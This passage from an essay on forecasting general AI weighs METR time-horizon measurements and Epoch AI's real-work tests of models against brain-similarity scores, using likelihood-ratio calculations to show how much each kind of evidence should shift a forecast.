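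By May 2026, these tasks had become too easy for the models, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new measurements for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

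In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Among tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, those that took longer were hardly any more difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. This applies to similarity scores too, so a rise from 0.4 to 0.5 may not represent the same improvement as a rise from 0.5 to 0.6.

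In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how errors in the human task times would affect the results. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months. At that rate, a factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, or roughly five months.

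The discrepancy is bigger when forecasters extend the horizons to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam (2026) compared such extrapolations with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if real-world horizons also double every four months. Naam argues that real-world horizons grow more slowly and that the gap is widening, which would make the delay longer. Still, a forecaster can convert this disagreement into months, and there is no comparable way to convert a disagreement about whether a model's correlation with IT is 0.5 or 0.6.

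### Testing models on an organisation's own work

The research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades them by the standards it applies to people. Unlike most benchmarks, these tasks require a model to gather context and use several tools. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

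*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six models. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the employee standard. A forecaster who looked only at benchmarks would have missed this shortfall.

Hong and colleagues give reasons why benchmark scores overstate how useful AI is. Designers often calibrate benchmarks against earlier AI rather than people and favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. Epoch's own test avoids much of this, but it covers the work of only one small research organisation, and people have to grade the results.

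This kind of test can still have a much larger likelihood ratio than a similarity score. Suppose a model had a 30% chance of meeting the employee standard by November 2026 if general AI is near, and a 5% chance if it is far. Success would have had a ratio of 6 and raised the forecast from 50% to 86%. The failure that Epoch found has a ratio of 0.70 / 0.95 = 0.74, which lowers the forecast from 50% to 42%. The more realistic pair of probabilities for a similarity score gave forecasts of 51.9% and 46.2%.

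Direct tests aren't independent either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and developers can train models by rewarding correct ones. If one training method raises scores on a dozen such benchmarks, the gains are closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve. METR's tasks that need judgment and Epoch's hand-graded work are valuable partly because that method may help less with them.

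### What a forecaster can still learn from the scores

Similarity scores are relevant to whether learning systems arrive at brain-like solutions without anyone designing them to, which ability tests can't show. If systems often do, that slightly favours the view that general learning methods are enough to reach general AI.

The effect on a forecast can be calculated in two steps. Suppose the forecaster gives a 50% chance that general learning methods are enough. If they are, general AI has a 70% chance of being near, and if they aren't, 30%, which makes 50% overall. Now a strong similarity result arrives with a ratio of 1.5 in favour of general methods being enough, and their chance rises from 50% to 60%:

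chance of "near" = 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 54%

If the forecaster's probability that general learning methods are enough to reach general AI changes by ten points, the forecast changes by only four. The change is smaller because these methods could be enough and still take decades, or could fall short and need only one more discovery, which might come quickly.

Similarity scores could move a forecast further if they came from brain regions that researchers have hardly tested, such as the frontal and parietal areas. If models trained only to solve problems developed activity like that in these areas, across several kinds of problem and under strict measures, this would extend the case for general methods from perception to reasoning. A forecaster who had already seen the models solve the problems would learn little more about what they can do, but would have better grounds for predicting where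 else they might succeed.

If the strongest models grew less like the brain while they kept gaining abilities, general AI would not be any further away. Forecasters would have less reason to use the brain to measure the work that remains, whether by listing the cortical areas that models don't match or by estimating the brain's computing power.
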